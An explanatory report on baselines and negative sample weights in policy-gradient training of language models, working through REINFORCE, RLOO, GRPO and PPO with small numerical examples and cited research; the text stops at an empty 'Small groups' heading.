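# Baselines and negative weights in policy-gradient training

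## How policy-gradient training turns rewards into updates

Policy-gradient methods are reinforcement-learning algorithms that sample outputs from a model, assign each output a number based on its reward, and adjust the model's parameters to make that output more or less likely, by an amount that depends on the number. The basic rule dates from the late 1980s and early 1990s, when researchers tried it on small networks. Developers now use later versions to train language models to follow instructions and solve mathematical problems.

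The *policy* is the model being trained. For a prompt x, it assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible output y. Sampling means drawing one output at random according to these probabilities, which is why a chatbot can give different answers to the same question. The *reward* is a number that scores an output. For a mathematics problem, it may come from a program that returns 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it usually comes from a reward model, a second network trained on pairs of responses in which a person has marked the better one.

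Training aims to raise the expected reward, the average reward of the policy's outputs with each output counted in proportion to its probability:

expected reward = sum over all outputs y of π(y|x) × R(y)

Training a neural network usually involves computing how the quantity of interest changes as each parameter changes. A grading program's score is not enough to compute this, since a 0 for a wrong answer doesn't show how the answer should change. Policy-gradient methods instead differentiate the probabilities the model assigns to its answers and treat the rewards as constants.

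### A policy with three outputs

Suppose a policy has only three possible outputs, A, B and C. It has one adjustable number for each, called a *logit* and written z. The *softmax* function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing it by the sum of the three exponentials.

p(A) = e^z(A) / (e^z(A) + e^z(B) + e^z(C))

Adding the same constant to all three logits leaves every probability unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter. Because the probabilities must sum to one, making one output more likely makes at least one other less likely, which has large consequences when there are billions of outputs rather than three.

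The *score* of an output is the gradient of the logarithm of its probability, which is a list of how fast log p changes as each parameter changes. A step along the score makes the output more likely, and a step against it makes the output less likely. For a softmax, log p(A) is the logit z(A) minus the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits. The score of A is therefore 1 − p(A) with respect to its own logit and −p(B) with respect to the logit z(B) of each other output B.

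If A, B and C have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the scores are these:

| Sampled output | Entry for A's logit | Entry for B's logit | Entry for C's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.5 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| B | −0.5 | +0.7 | −0.2 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.8 |

Each row sums to zero. The entry for an output's own logit is largest for C, the rarest output, and would be only 0.01 for an output that already had probability 0.99.

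The example is simplified in that each logit can change independently. In a neural network, the logits all depend on the same parameters, so the score has one entry for every parameter, and a step that makes one output more likely can also make other outputs more likely, including outputs for other prompts.

### The REINFORCE update

The gradient of the expected reward is the sum, over all outputs, of the reward times the gradient of the output's probability. As it stands that sum is useless, because nobody can list all the outputs. But the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, an identity from elementary calculus that the field calls the log-derivative trick. Substituting it gives:

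gradient of expected reward = sum over y of π(y|x) × R(y) × score(y)

The right-hand side is now an average of reward times score over outputs drawn from the policy, so we can estimate it by sampling. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* and *Part 3* of OpenAI's course on deep reinforcement learning both derive the method this way.

The logarithm also corrects for how often each output is sampled. Without it, a common output would get more total upward push than a rare one merely because it appears in more samples. The gradient of the log-probability is the gradient of the probability divided by the probability, and this division cancels the advantage on average.

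The resulting rule is REINFORCE. Draw some outputs, multiply the score of each by its reward, average the products, and move the parameters a small step in that direction:

change in parameters = learning rate × average over samples of (reward × score)

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, stated the rule for networks of units with random outputs and called it REINFORCE. The name stands for "reward increment = nonnegative factor × offset reinforcement × characteristic eligibility". The nonnegative factor is the learning rate, and the characteristic eligibility is the score. The offset reinforcement is the reward minus a baseline, a reference value. With a baseline of zero, the rule is the plain one above.

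A sample's *weight* is the number that multiplies its score, however that number is computed. (In this report, "weight" never means a neural network parameter.) In plain REINFORCE, the weight is the reward. A positive weight makes the sampled output more likely, a negative weight makes it less likely, and a sample with zero weight has no effect.

### The expected update and the sampled update

If the three outputs A, B and C receive rewards of 3, 2 and 1, the expected reward is 0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.3. The *expected update* is the exact average of reward times score over the policy's distribution. It raises A's logit, lowers B's slightly and lowers C's more.

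A training run never computes that average. It draws a finite batch and computes the *sampled update*. Say the batch has four outputs and they happen to be A, B, B and C:

| | A's logit | B's logit | C's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected update | +0.35 | −0.09 | −0.26 |
| Sampled update from the batch A, B, B, C | −0.25 | +0.40 | −0.15 |

On this batch, REINFORCE makes the best output less likely and the middling one more likely. With a learning rate of 0.1, the expected update would raise the expected reward from 2.30 to about 2.32, while the sampled update lowers it to about 2.29. This batch is not unusual, since about 11 percent of batches of four contain one A, two Bs and one C.

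Williams proved that if all parameters share one learning rate, the average REINFORCE update equals that rate times the gradient of the expected reward. The update from a single batch is therefore an unbiased estimate of this quantity, meaning that its errors average to zero over many batches. Larger batches reduce the typical error, but halving it takes four times as many samples.

The errors from small batches may not average out over a long run, because each update changes the policy that produces the next batch. If an unlucky batch makes B more common, the next batch tends to contain more Bs, and so on. Williams acknowledged that his theorem does not establish where a run ends up, and he pointed to a simple two-action learner, a special case of REINFORCE, with a known outcome. Its expected movement is always towards the better action, but it ends up choosing a single action forever, and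 there is always some chance that this is the worse one. He compared it to a random walk between two absorbing barriers, where a drift towards one barrier still leaves some chance of ending at the other.

Two training rules can have the same expected update, yet make different updates on every batch and lead to different policies. REINFORCE with a baseline and REINFORCE without one are an example. Most of the arguments about baselines are about how much the average update matters compared with the individual updates.

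### Language models

A language model writes its output in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary and applies a softmax. Each step therefore works like the three-output policy above, but with many more possible outputs. Llama 3, Meta's 2024 model, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the score of a response is the sum of the scores of its tokens.

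The reward usually arrives only once the response is complete. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) conclude that one may as well treat the entire response as a single action, since no true reward exists for half a sentence. Every token in the response then receives the same weight. If a long solution goes wrong in its last line, the sound steps before the mistake get the same weight as the mistake itself. Williams had already studied episodes of many steps with a single reward at the end. He reported that learning was especially slow, which did not surprise him because the method spreads credit and blame evenly over all the preceding steps.

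In RLHF, developers commonly subtract a penalty from the reward model's output before using it in the update. The penalty grows as the policy makes a response more likely than the original model did, and is meant to stop the policy from drifting into text that the reward model scores highly but people don't like. Ahmadian and colleagues consider the penalty crucial because the text loses coherence without it. According to Lambert, many developers now switch it off when training on problems with checkable answers.

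A batch can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible responses. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that the resulting sampling error is less of a problem than this suggests, because a pre-trained model puts nearly all its probability on a few tokens at each step. They compared four ways of computing the weights when training a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on dialogue data. The noisiest, which was also the only one free of systematic error, reached the highest reward. This is decent evidence for preference training from a strong starting point, but weaker evidence for hard reasoning problems, where a correct answer may be rare in any batch.

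Three current methods come up repeatedly in what follows, and all of them keep the basic product of weight and score:

- Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) takes several small steps on each batch, limits how far each step can profit from changing a token's probability, and usually trains an extra network to predict the reward still to come, so that different tokens can have different weights.
- REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) samples several responses to each prompt and weights each one by its reward minus the average reward of the others.
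- Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) also samples a group of responses per prompt, weights each by how far its reward lies above or below the group's average (typically in units of the group's standard deviation), and keeps PPO's limit on steps while dropping the extra network.

### On-policy, off-policy, pass@k and entropy

The derivation of REINFORCE assumed that the samples come from the policy being trained. Training is *on-policy* when that holds and *off-policy* when the samples come from some other distribution, such as an older copy of the model. Strictly speaking, a batch is on-policy for only one step, because the step changes the policy. Programmers implement the update by minimising a "loss" whose gradient matches the policy gradient at the current parameters, on fresh data. OpenAI warns newcomers that after the first step on a batch, this loss no longer tracks performance,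 and minimising it further can drive it towards minus infinity while the policy gets much worse.

PPO reuses batches after the policy has changed, and corrects for the change by multiplying each term by the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one. It also caps the benefit from moving that ratio. In the RLHF runs of Ahmadian and colleagues, the cap took effect less than 5 percent of the time on average, which suggests that those runs stayed close to on-policy. Runs that reuse older samples more heavily can behave quite differently.

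Besides average reward, it is worth measuring a trained model's *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Suppose model A has a 10 percent chance of solving any problem on each attempt, while model B always solves 20 percent of the problems and never solves the rest. Model B has the higher pass@1, at 20 percent to 10, but model A has the higher pass@8, at 57 percent to 20. Training can therefore improve pass@1 but lower pass@k for larger k if it concentrates the model on answers it could already find and removes the variety that helped it solve harder problems.

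*Entropy* measures the spread of probability behind that variety. It is the average of −log p over the policy's outputs. The three-output policy with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has an entropy of 1.03, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three equally likely outputs. A policy with probabilities 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 has an entropy of 0.11. As the entropy of a softmax policy approaches zero, learning from its own samples stalls. Almost every sample is the same output, whose score, one minus its probability, is almost zero, so even a large reward or penalty hardly moves the logits.

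## Why low-reward samples rise without a baseline and fall with one

When all rewards are positive, plain REINFORCE can make even the policy's worst output more likely. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline. The argument for doing so has four steps:

1. Without a baseline, positive rewards give positive weights, so a poor output becomes more likely whenever it comes up.
2. Other outputs lose the probability that the sampled output gains, and some of them may be better.
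3. A baseline between the lowest and the highest reward gives low-reward samples negative weights, so they become less likely.
4. Subtracting the baseline leaves the expected update exactly as it was.

A baseline doesn't change the expected update, so poor outputs must become less likely on average even without one. This is easiest to see with numbers.

### One sample at a time

Suppose the earlier policy still gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but their rewards are now 5, 6 and 7. A is the most common output and has the lowest reward. The baseline is the expected reward, 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 7 = 5.7.

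Suppose the policy draws A. Without a baseline, the update is A's score, (+0.5, −0.3, −0.2), times 5. The logits of A, B and C change by (+2.5, −1.5, −1.0), so the worst output's logit rises and those of both better outputs fall. With the baseline, the weight is 5 − 5.7 = −0.7, and the same draw changes the logits by (−0.35, +0.21, +0.14). The table gives the updates for all three draws, before multiplying by the learning rate.

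| Draw | Probability | Weight, no baseline | Change in logits of A, B, C | Weight, baseline 5.7 | Change in logits of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 5 | +2.5, −1.5, −1.0 | −0.7 | −0.35, +0.21, +0.14 |
| B | 0.3 | 6 | −3.0, +4.2, −1.2 | +0.3 | −0.15, +0.21, −0.06 |
| C | 0.2 | 7 | −3.5, −2.1, +5.6 | +1.3 | −0.65, −0.39, +1.04 |

To get the expected update, multiply each row by the probability of that draw and add up the columns. Without a baseline:

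- A's logit: 0.5 × 2.5 − 0.3 × 3.0 − 0.2 × 3.5 = −0.35
- B's logit: −0.5 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 4.2 − 0.2 × 2.1 = +0.09
- C's logit: −0.5 × 1.0 − 0.3 × 1.2 + 0.2 × 5.6 = +0.26

With the baseline:

- A's logit: −0.5 × 0.35 − 0.3 × 0.15 − 0.2 × 0.65 = −0.35
- B's logit: 0.5 × 0.21 + 0.3 × 0.21 − 0.2 × 0.39 = +0.09
- C's logit: 0.5 × 0.14 − 0.3 × 0.06 + 0.2 × 1.04 = +0.26

So without a baseline, A's logit falls on average, but only because of the draws that are not A. It rises by 2.5 when A is drawn, which happens half the time, and falls by 3.0 or 3.5 otherwise. The expected update is small because these large movements nearly cancel, but they may not cancel in a small batch.

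With a learning rate of 0.1, a single draw of A without a baseline raises A's probability from 0.50 to 0.59 and lowers the expected reward from 5.70 to 5.57. With the baseline of 5.7, the same draw lowers A's probability to 0.49 and raises the expected reward to 5.72. For small steps, all three possible draws raise the expected reward with this baseline, while half of all draws lower the expected reward without it.

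Even with a baseline, an update from a single sample can lower the expected reward. Suppose outputs A, B and C have probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 and rewards 1, 0.8 and 0, and the baseline is the average reward, 0.76. B is slightly better than average, so drawing it makes it more likely. But most of the probability it gains comes from A, which has a higher reward, so the expected reward falls. The drop is small because B's weight, its reward minus the baseline, is only 0.04.

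### Why the expected update stays the same

The two sets of sums agree because the score averages to zero over the policy's own outputs. The proof is short. By the log-derivative trick, an output's probability times its score is the gradient of its probability. Therefore:

sum over y of π(y|x) × score(y) = sum over y of the gradient of π(y|x) = gradient of the sum over y of π(y|x) = gradient of 1 = 0

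In the example, the score's entry for A's logit is +0.5 when the draw is A and −0.5 when it isn't, so its average is 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0. Subtracting a baseline b from every reward subtracts b times the average score from the expected update. Since the average score is zero, the expected update is the same for any value of b.

Williams proved in 1992 that subtracting a baseline does not bias the gradient estimate, but this is easy to miss. *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Weaver and Tao, 2013, originally from 2001) points to a 1998 analysis in which Marbach and Tsitsiklis subtracted the average reward and warned that any other baseline would introduce a bias proportional to its distance from that average, without noticing that the constant of proportionality is zero.

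The proof moves b outside the sum over outputs, which is valid only if b does not depend on which output the policy samples. If the baseline were the sampled output's own reward, for example, every weight would be zero and the policy would never learn.

The baseline may depend on the prompt, the current parameters, the rewards of earlier samples, or anything else except the response being scored. Williams allowed a running average of past rewards as long as the current reward has not yet been added. RLOO also meets this condition because it averages only the rewards of the other responses.

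GRPO's group average includes the response's own reward, so it technically breaks the condition. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, show that this is harmless for the group average alone. Suppose four responses to a prompt earn 5, 5, 6 and 7. The last one is 1.25 above the group average of 5.75, and 1.67 above the average of the other three. The second difference is 4/3 of the first, and this ratio is the same for every response in the group. Using the group average therefore shrinks the whole update by a fixed factor, which a slightly higher learning rate makes up for. The result doesn't extend to GRPO's usual division by the group's standard deviation, which varies from group to group.

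### The gradient as a covariance

The zero average also gives a more informative way to write the policy gradient. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. It is positive when they tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. Because the average score is zero, the product of the averages vanishes, which leaves:

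policy gradient = average of (reward × score) = covariance of reward and score

Williams wrote that REINFORCE essentially measures the correlation between variations in a unit's behaviour and the resulting variations in performance. Adding a constant to one of two quantities does not change their covariance, so subtracting a constant baseline from the reward does not change the expected gradient.

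For the three-output policy, the covariance has a simple form. The score's entry for C's logit is 0.8 when the draw is C and −0.2 when it isn't, so it is just a marker for whether the policy drew C, shifted to average zero. Its covariance with the reward works out as:

expected change in C's logit = p(C) × (reward of C − expected reward) = 0.2 × (7 − 5.7) = +0.26

The same formula gives 0.3 × 0.3 = +0.09 for B and 0.5 × (−0.7) = −0.35 for A. An output's *advantage* is its reward minus the expected reward for its prompt. On average, an output's logit rises if its advantage is positive and falls if it is negative, with or without a baseline. The factor p(C) also means that the logit of an excellent but rare output rises slowly, because the policy seldom samples it.

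In a finite batch, the scores do not average to zero, and here the baseline does make a difference. Any update without a baseline splits exactly into two parts:

average of (reward × score) = average of ((reward − batch average) × score) + batch average × average score

For this policy, the average score's entry for each logit is the corresponding output's share of the batch minus its probability. If A has probability 0.5 but makes up three quarters of the batch, the entry is +0.25. Multiplying the average score by the batch's average reward gives a push towards outputs that are overrepresented in the batch. This push contains no information about which outputs are better. It would be there even if all outputs earned the same reward, and it grows with the average reward.

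Consider a batch of three As and one B, which comes up about 15 percent of the time. The average reward is 5.25, and the update splits like this:

| | A's logit | B's logit | C's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part due to differences in reward | −0.188 | +0.188 | 0 |
| Batch average × average score | +1.313 | −0.263 | −1.050 |
| Whole update without a baseline | +1.125 | −0.075 | −1.050 |

The differences in reward correctly favour B over A, but the surplus of As in the batch outweighs them. Subtracting the batch average from each reward removes the middle row and leaves the top row.

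Han and Hu point out that one can remove it either by subtracting the average reward from the rewards, or by leaving the rewards as they are and subtracting the average score from the scores. Both methods give the same update on every batch. With the second, all the weights stay positive, yet A still falls and B still rises by the same amounts. The negative sign on a particular sample therefore depends partly on how the update is written. The baseline contributes centring, which is usually done with negative weights.

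### Does every sampled output go up?

People often argue for baselines by saying that positive rewards make every sampled output more likely. This is correct for a single sample. A small step changes the sampled output's log-probability by about the learning rate times the weight times the squared length of its score (the gradient of its log-probability), and a squared length is never negative. This holds for a large network as well as for three independent logits.

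For batches, the summary can be wrong. When each output has its own logit, the average update from a batch is:

change in an output's logit = average weight × (output's share of the total weight − output's probability)

With positive weights, an output's logit therefore rises only if its share of the batch's total weight exceeds its current probability. In a batch with one A, one B and one C, the weights are 5, 6 and 7, so A's share is 5/18, or 28 percent, which is below its probability of 50 percent. The update is (−1.33, +0.20, +1.13), and A falls despite its weight of +5. In the batch of three As and one B, B falls even though it is better than average and has a weight of +6, because its share is 6/21, or 29 percent, which is below its probability of 30 percent.

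Without a baseline, a sampled output with a positive reward can still become less likely when the sampled outputs already have large probabilities. This is less likely to happen with language models, where any particular long response may have a probability below one in a billion. Suppose a batch has eight different responses to a prompt, with rewards between 5 and 7. Each response has at least 9 percent of the total reward weight, far more than its probability. If every response had its own logit, all eight would become more likely, including the worst, and the countless responses missing from the batch would become less likely as a group.

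However, responses share tokens and parameters instead of each having its own logit. Only a handful of tokens may be plausible at the first position, so the eight responses can begin with tokens that compete for probability much as A, B and C do. A token that leads to good responses can then take probability from one that leads to bad responses, even when all the weights are positive. How closely an actual run resembles the case of eight separate logits is an empirical question.

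### The zero point of the reward

Without a baseline, whether low-reward samples rise or fall depends on where zero falls on the reward scale, which is often arbitrary. A reward model trained only on comparisons has no natural zero, since adding a constant to all its ratings leaves every comparison unchanged.

The constant doesn't change the goal of training either. If the rewards for A, B and C are 105, 106 and 107, the best policy still always produces C, and the expected update is still (−0.35, +0.09, +0.26). But without a baseline, the update from a single draw of A becomes (+52.5, −31.5, −21.0). With a learning rate of 0.1, this update raises A's probability from 0.5 to 0.9996. Keeping the jump as small as it was before would require a learning rate 21 times lower, which would also make the average step toward the best policy 21 times smaller. If the baseline also goes up by 100, adding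 the constant leaves every update unchanged.

Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, call this behaviour *committal* because the policy commits to whatever it has just done, regardless of quality. Williams saw it in a unit that draws a number from a bell curve and learns the curve's centre and width. When rewards were never negative and there was no baseline, the width could shrink to zero before the centre reached any local maximum of the reward, which ended the search.

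A constant baseline can also be too high. If we subtract 10 from the original rewards, they become −5, −4 and −3, and every draw lowers the probability of the sampled output. Even a draw of C, the best output, changes the logits by (+1.5, +0.9, −2.4).

Adding a constant to every reward leaves the expected update unchanged only if the score averages to zero. Han and Hu show that the average is generally not zero when developers reuse samples from another policy and cap the factors that correct for the difference.

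### Rewards of 0 and 1

When a grader returns only 0 or 1 and there is no baseline, failures have a weight of zero. They drop out of the update, so the complaint that bad samples get pushed up doesn't apply here.

With rewards of 0 and 1 and no baseline, the REINFORCE gradient estimate is the sum of the scores of the successful samples, divided by the number of samples in the batch. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example texts, also moves the parameters along the scores of its examples. So this update is the same as sampling from the model, discarding the failures and taking a step of supervised fine-tuning on the rest, apart from the length of the step. The equivalence requires fresh samples for each step, because a model trained repeatedly on a fixed set of its past successes soon differs from the policy that produced them.

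Say C is the only correct answer, so that the rewards are 0, 0 and 1. Without a baseline, a draw of A or B changes nothing, which is 80 percent of all draws. A draw of C changes the logits by (−0.5, −0.3, +0.8). With the expected reward of 0.2 as the baseline, every draw has an effect:

| Draw | Weight, no baseline | Change in logits of A, B, C | Weight, baseline 0.2 | Change in logits of A, B, C |
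|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | −0.2 | −0.10, +0.06, +0.04 |
| B | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | −0.2 | +0.10, −0.14, +0.04 |
| C | 1 | −0.5, −0.3, +0.8 | +0.8 | −0.40, −0.24, +0.64 |
| Average over all draws | | −0.10, −0.06, +0.16 | | −0.10, −0.06, +0.16 |

The average update is again the same with and without a baseline. Both methods teach the policy to avoid A and B, but without a baseline it learns this only when it draws C. With a baseline, it also learns from drawing a wrong answer, but this doesn't clearly indicate the right one, because drawing A raises B, which is also wrong, by more than it raises C.

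A grader that returns −1 for failure and +1 for success gives the same update as a 0-or-1 grader with a baseline of 0.5 and twice the learning rate. Two developers who use the same test of correctness and no explicit baseline may therefore differ in whether they train with negative weights, because one scores failure as −1 and the other as 0.

Williams showed that REINFORCE with two outputs and rewards of 0 or 1 coincides with linear reward-inaction, an older rule from the theory of learning automata. Under this rule, the learner shifts towards an action after a success and does not change after a failure. It can end up on the worse action forever. A related rule, associative reward-penalty, adds a smaller shift towards the opposite output after a failure. In Williams's preliminary tests on larger networks, REINFORCE often needed a carefully chosen reward function to find a solution, while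 reward-penalty generally worked with simpler ones.

### Where the baseline came from

The idea goes back at least to Sutton's 1984 doctoral dissertation at the University of Massachusetts, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*. Its method, *reinforcement comparison*, keeps a running estimate of the expected reward and learns from the difference between each new reward and that estimate. According to Williams, Sutton compared several algorithms on networks of a single two-output unit, and REINFORCE with reinforcement comparison beat all the others. Sutton proposed the average reward as the natural standard of comparison but, as Weaver and Tao note, gave no analytical reason for it.

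Williams's theorem holds for every permitted baseline, so it gives no reason to choose one over another. The reason came from extensive experiments, which led Williams to the "inescapable conclusion" that an adaptive baseline can greatly speed up learning and sometimes changes its outcome.

He explained this with a unit that has two possible outputs, each with a fixed positive reward. With no baseline, the unit follows a random walk that may end at the worse output. With any baseline between the two rewards, every step moves towards the better output, because making one of two outputs less likely makes the other more likely. This guarantee doesn't extend to three outputs. In the A, B and C example, a draw of B lowers C even with the baseline.

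Researchers later looked for the baseline that makes the sampled updates vary least, and in 1990 Dayan found it for the case of two outputs. Weaver and Tao give his formula, which weights each output's reward by the probability of the other output. Suppose the good output has probability 0.9 and reward 1, and the bad one has probability 0.1 and reward 0. The average reward is 0.9, but Dayan's baseline is 0.1. With his baseline, the good output's logit rises by 0.09 whichever output is sampled. With a baseline of 0.9, it rises by 0.01 when the good output is sampled and by 0.81 when the bad one is, which also averages 0.09. Dayan's simulations showed only a slight gain in speed over the average reward, and Williams thought that a convincing advantage had yet to appear.

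Weaver and Tao then gave a reason for Sutton's choice in tasks where an agent acts continuously and receives a stream of rewards. Algorithms for such tasks usually apply a discount factor between 0 and 1, which gives an action less credit for rewards that arrive long after it. Weaver and Tao proved that as this factor approaches 1, the constant baseline that gives the lowest variance approaches the long-run average reward. In a test on a three-state system, the best baseline was about 0.6 times the average reward with a discount factor of 0.4, and very close to the average reward with a factor of 0.99.

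In *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning*, Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter (2004) treated baselines as control variates, a general statistical technique for estimating an average from noisy samples. The technique subtracts from each sample a correlated quantity whose average is known. For policy gradients, that quantity is the baseline times the score, and its average is zero. They found that the average reward can be a suboptimal baseline, and that the extra variance from using any baseline other than the best one grows with a weighted squared distance between the two.

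In the A, B and C example, the variance of a single draw's update, summed over the three logits, is 22.6 without a baseline, 0.25 with the average reward of 5.7 as the baseline, and 0.19 with the best constant, which is about 6.0. A baseline that is only roughly right therefore gives almost all of the reduction. Han and Hu conclude that the average reward may be far from optimal for language models. They observe that longer responses tend to have larger scores, and that length is often correlated with reward. When the size of the score is correlated with reward, the baseline with the lowest variance moves away from the average.

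## Which outputs fall above and below the baseline

With graded rewards, such as a reward model's, the choice of baseline can change the sign of a response's weight. If the policy samples a response with reward 6, the update makes it more likely under a baseline of 5.7 and less likely under a baseline of 6.1. When rewards are only 0 or 1, any baseline strictly between them gives correct answers a positive weight and wrong answers a negative one, so the choice affects only the sizes of the weights.

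### Five baselines

The simplest baseline is a constant. A close relative is the running average, which moves a little towards each new reward:

new baseline = old baseline + rate × (reward − old baseline)

A constant baseline and the average reward of a whole batch share a drawback: each applies the same value to every prompt, whether easy or hard. Suppose responses to an easy prompt earn rewards between 5 and 7, and responses to a hard prompt earn between 1 and 3. With a baseline of 4, every response to the easy prompt gets a positive weight, including the worst, and every response to the hard prompt gets a negative weight, including the best.

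Rewards of +1 and −1 are equivalent, up to a factor of two, to rewards of 1 and 0 with a constant baseline of 0.5. On a prompt that the policy solves 90 percent of the time, the average weight is +0.8, so training mostly raises the probability of whatever the policy sampled. On a prompt that it solves 10 percent of the time, the average weight is −0.8.

A value baseline is the policy's expected reward for the particular prompt. PPO's extra network, V, learns to predict it by minimising the squared error:

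average of (reward − V(x))² = variance of the reward + (expected reward − V(x))²

Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use this identity in *Shrinking the Variance* to show that the best prediction is the expected reward. A response then gets a positive weight if its reward is above the policy's average for that prompt, however easy or hard the prompt is.

RLOO and GRPO instead estimate the expected reward from m responses to the same prompt:

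leave-one-out baseline for a response = sum of the other m − 1 rewards / (m − 1)

group-mean baseline = sum of all m rewards / m

Both favour responses that did better than the ones sampled alongside them.

The variance-minimising baseline comes from a short calculation. For a single sample, the only part of the update's variance that depends on the baseline b is the average of (squared length of the score) × (reward − b)². Setting its derivative to zero gives:

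best b = average of (squared score length × reward) / average of squared score length

This is an average reward in which outputs with longer scores count for more. In the A, B and C example with rewards of 5, 6 and 7, the squared lengths are 0.38, 0.78 and 0.98. The formula gives a baseline of 6.01, so B has a weight of −0.01 even though its reward is above the average of 5.7. B's logit still rises on average, but now because of draws of A, which push A down and B up.

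Measuring the score of every response separately would be expensive in a large model. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline*, assume that the gradients of different tokens are roughly at right angles and similar in size. The squared length of a response's score is then proportional to its number of tokens, and the best baseline becomes an average weighted by length:

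b = sum of (length × reward) / sum of lengths

### Eight responses, two of them correct

Suppose the policy answers a problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. For the length-weighted row, suppose also that the correct answers have 500 tokens each and the wrong ones 1,500.

| Baseline | Value | Weight of a correct answer | Weight of a wrong answer |
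|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Constant | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Group mean | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| Leave-one-out | 1/7 for correct, 2/7 for wrong | +0.857 | −0.286 |
| Group mean, then division by the standard deviation | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Length-weighted mean | 0.10 | +0.90 | −0.10 |

The leave-one-out weights are 8/7 times the group-mean weights for both correct and wrong answers. With either baseline, the eight weights add up to zero. For the group mean, two answers at +0.75 balance six at −0.25. With the constant baseline, the weights add up to −2. With the length-weighted mean, they add up to +1.2 across answers but to zero across tokens, since 1,000 tokens at +0.90 balance 9,000 at −0.10.

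Hao and colleagues' average includes the response being scored. This shrinks a response's weight by its share of the group's tokens, so long responses lose slightly more than short ones and the update is slightly biased. Hao and colleagues trained a model on long worked solutions, then compared their baseline with GRPO on mathematics problems, using eight responses per problem and fresh samples for every update. Average accuracy differed by at most 0.54 percentage points on three test sets, and GRPO was slightly ahead on one of them. The largest gap was in pass@16 on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, where their method scored 85.3 percent and GRPO 81.3. The exam has only 30 problems, so this gap is little more than one problem. Unlike their method, GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the baseline.

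Dividing by the standard deviation never changes a weight's sign, but it changes how much each prompt counts. With one correct answer in eight, the group-mean weights are +0.875 and −0.125, and their absolute values total 1.75. With four correct answers, the total is 4. Division raises these totals to 5.3 and 8, so prompts that the policy almost always fails or almost always solves gain influence relative to the rest. With graded rewards, it can also magnify trivial differences. If half of a group scores 5.00 and the other half 5.02, the weights go from ±0.01 to ±1, the same as if half the answers were right and half wrong. According to Zeng and colleagues, recent work has found that the division biases the training objective without improving results.

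### Groups with equal rewards

If all eight answers are wrong or all eight are right, each reward equals the group mean (0 or 1), so every weight is 0. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change this. The standard deviation is also 0, so programmers add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing 0 by 0, and the weights stay at 0. When a policy has a 5 percent chance of solving a problem, about 66 percent of groups of eight contain no correct answer and contribute nothing.

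A constant baseline of 0.5 would give each of the eight wrong answers a weight of −0.5. This would change the policy, but the group contains no evidence about which responses would be better.

If nearly all of the policy's possible responses to a prompt earn the same reward, no baseline can help. The expected update is the covariance of reward and score, and a quantity that hardly varies has almost no covariance with anything. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a bound for language models:

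length of expected gradient ≤ 6 × L × γ × (standard deviation of reward)^(2/3)

L is the number of tokens in the output, and γ is the greatest sensitivity of the logits to the parameters. The bound holds even when the expected reward is far below the maximum. In a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, three contained many prompts with low rewards and almost no variation in reward, and reinforcement learning barely improved the responses to them. Supervised fine-tuning beforehand helped by making the rewards for the policy's responses more varied. On some datasets, fine-tuning on 1 percent of the prompts was enough for reinforcement learning to reach about 95 percent of the reward it reached after fine-tuning on all of them.

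### The threshold moves

As the policy improves, its expected reward rises, and responses that used to score above the baseline start to score below it. The table shows A, B and C over four exact expected updates, with a learning rate of 1 and the expected reward as the baseline.

| Updates so far | Expected reward | Weight of B (reward 6) | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.70 | +0.30 | 0.30 |
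| 1 | 5.90 | +0.10 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 6.11 | −0.11 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 6.30 | −0.30 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 6.48 | −0.48 | 0.26 |

B's reward stays at 6, but B's weight changes sign when the expected reward passes 6, which happens here as C becomes more common than A.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses policies that follow the exact gradient in very small steps. Under these conditions the expected reward never falls, so an output that starts below average, like A, stays there. An output that starts above average but is not the best eventually falls below average if the expected reward gets close enough to the best output's reward. In actual runs, sampling errors and updates for other prompts can lower the expected reward, so an output may cross the average several times.

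When outputs share parameters, giving an output a negative weight doesn't guarantee that it becomes less likely. Shang and colleagues split the change in an output's logit into a contribution from the output itself and contributions from the others. The output's own contribution has the same sign as its advantage, but the contribution from a similar output with a high reward can outweigh it.

### Small groups

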